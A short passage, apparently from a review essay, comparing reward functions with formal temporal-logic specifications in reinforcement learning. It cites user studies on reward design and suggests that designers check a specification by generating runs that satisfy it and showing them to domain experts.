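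None of these studies compared formulas with rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) tested people on designing rewards, but not on writing formal specifications. Participants worked faster and produced better rewards when they designed a separate reward for each environment. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that users may often find it easier to specify a task directly than to demonstrate it, but they did not test this with users. *Reward Machines* (2020) acknowledges that its formalism does not in general solve the problem of rewards that fail to capture what the designer meant.

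Rewards aren't easy to inspect either. Knox and colleagues found the flaws in published driving rewards by calculating returns for example drives rather than by reading the formulas. Designers can check a specification similarly, by generating runs that satisfy it and showing them to someone who knows the job. A site manager who can't read temporal logic would object to a run in which the quadcopter flies through a power line, if the simulation includes the power line.
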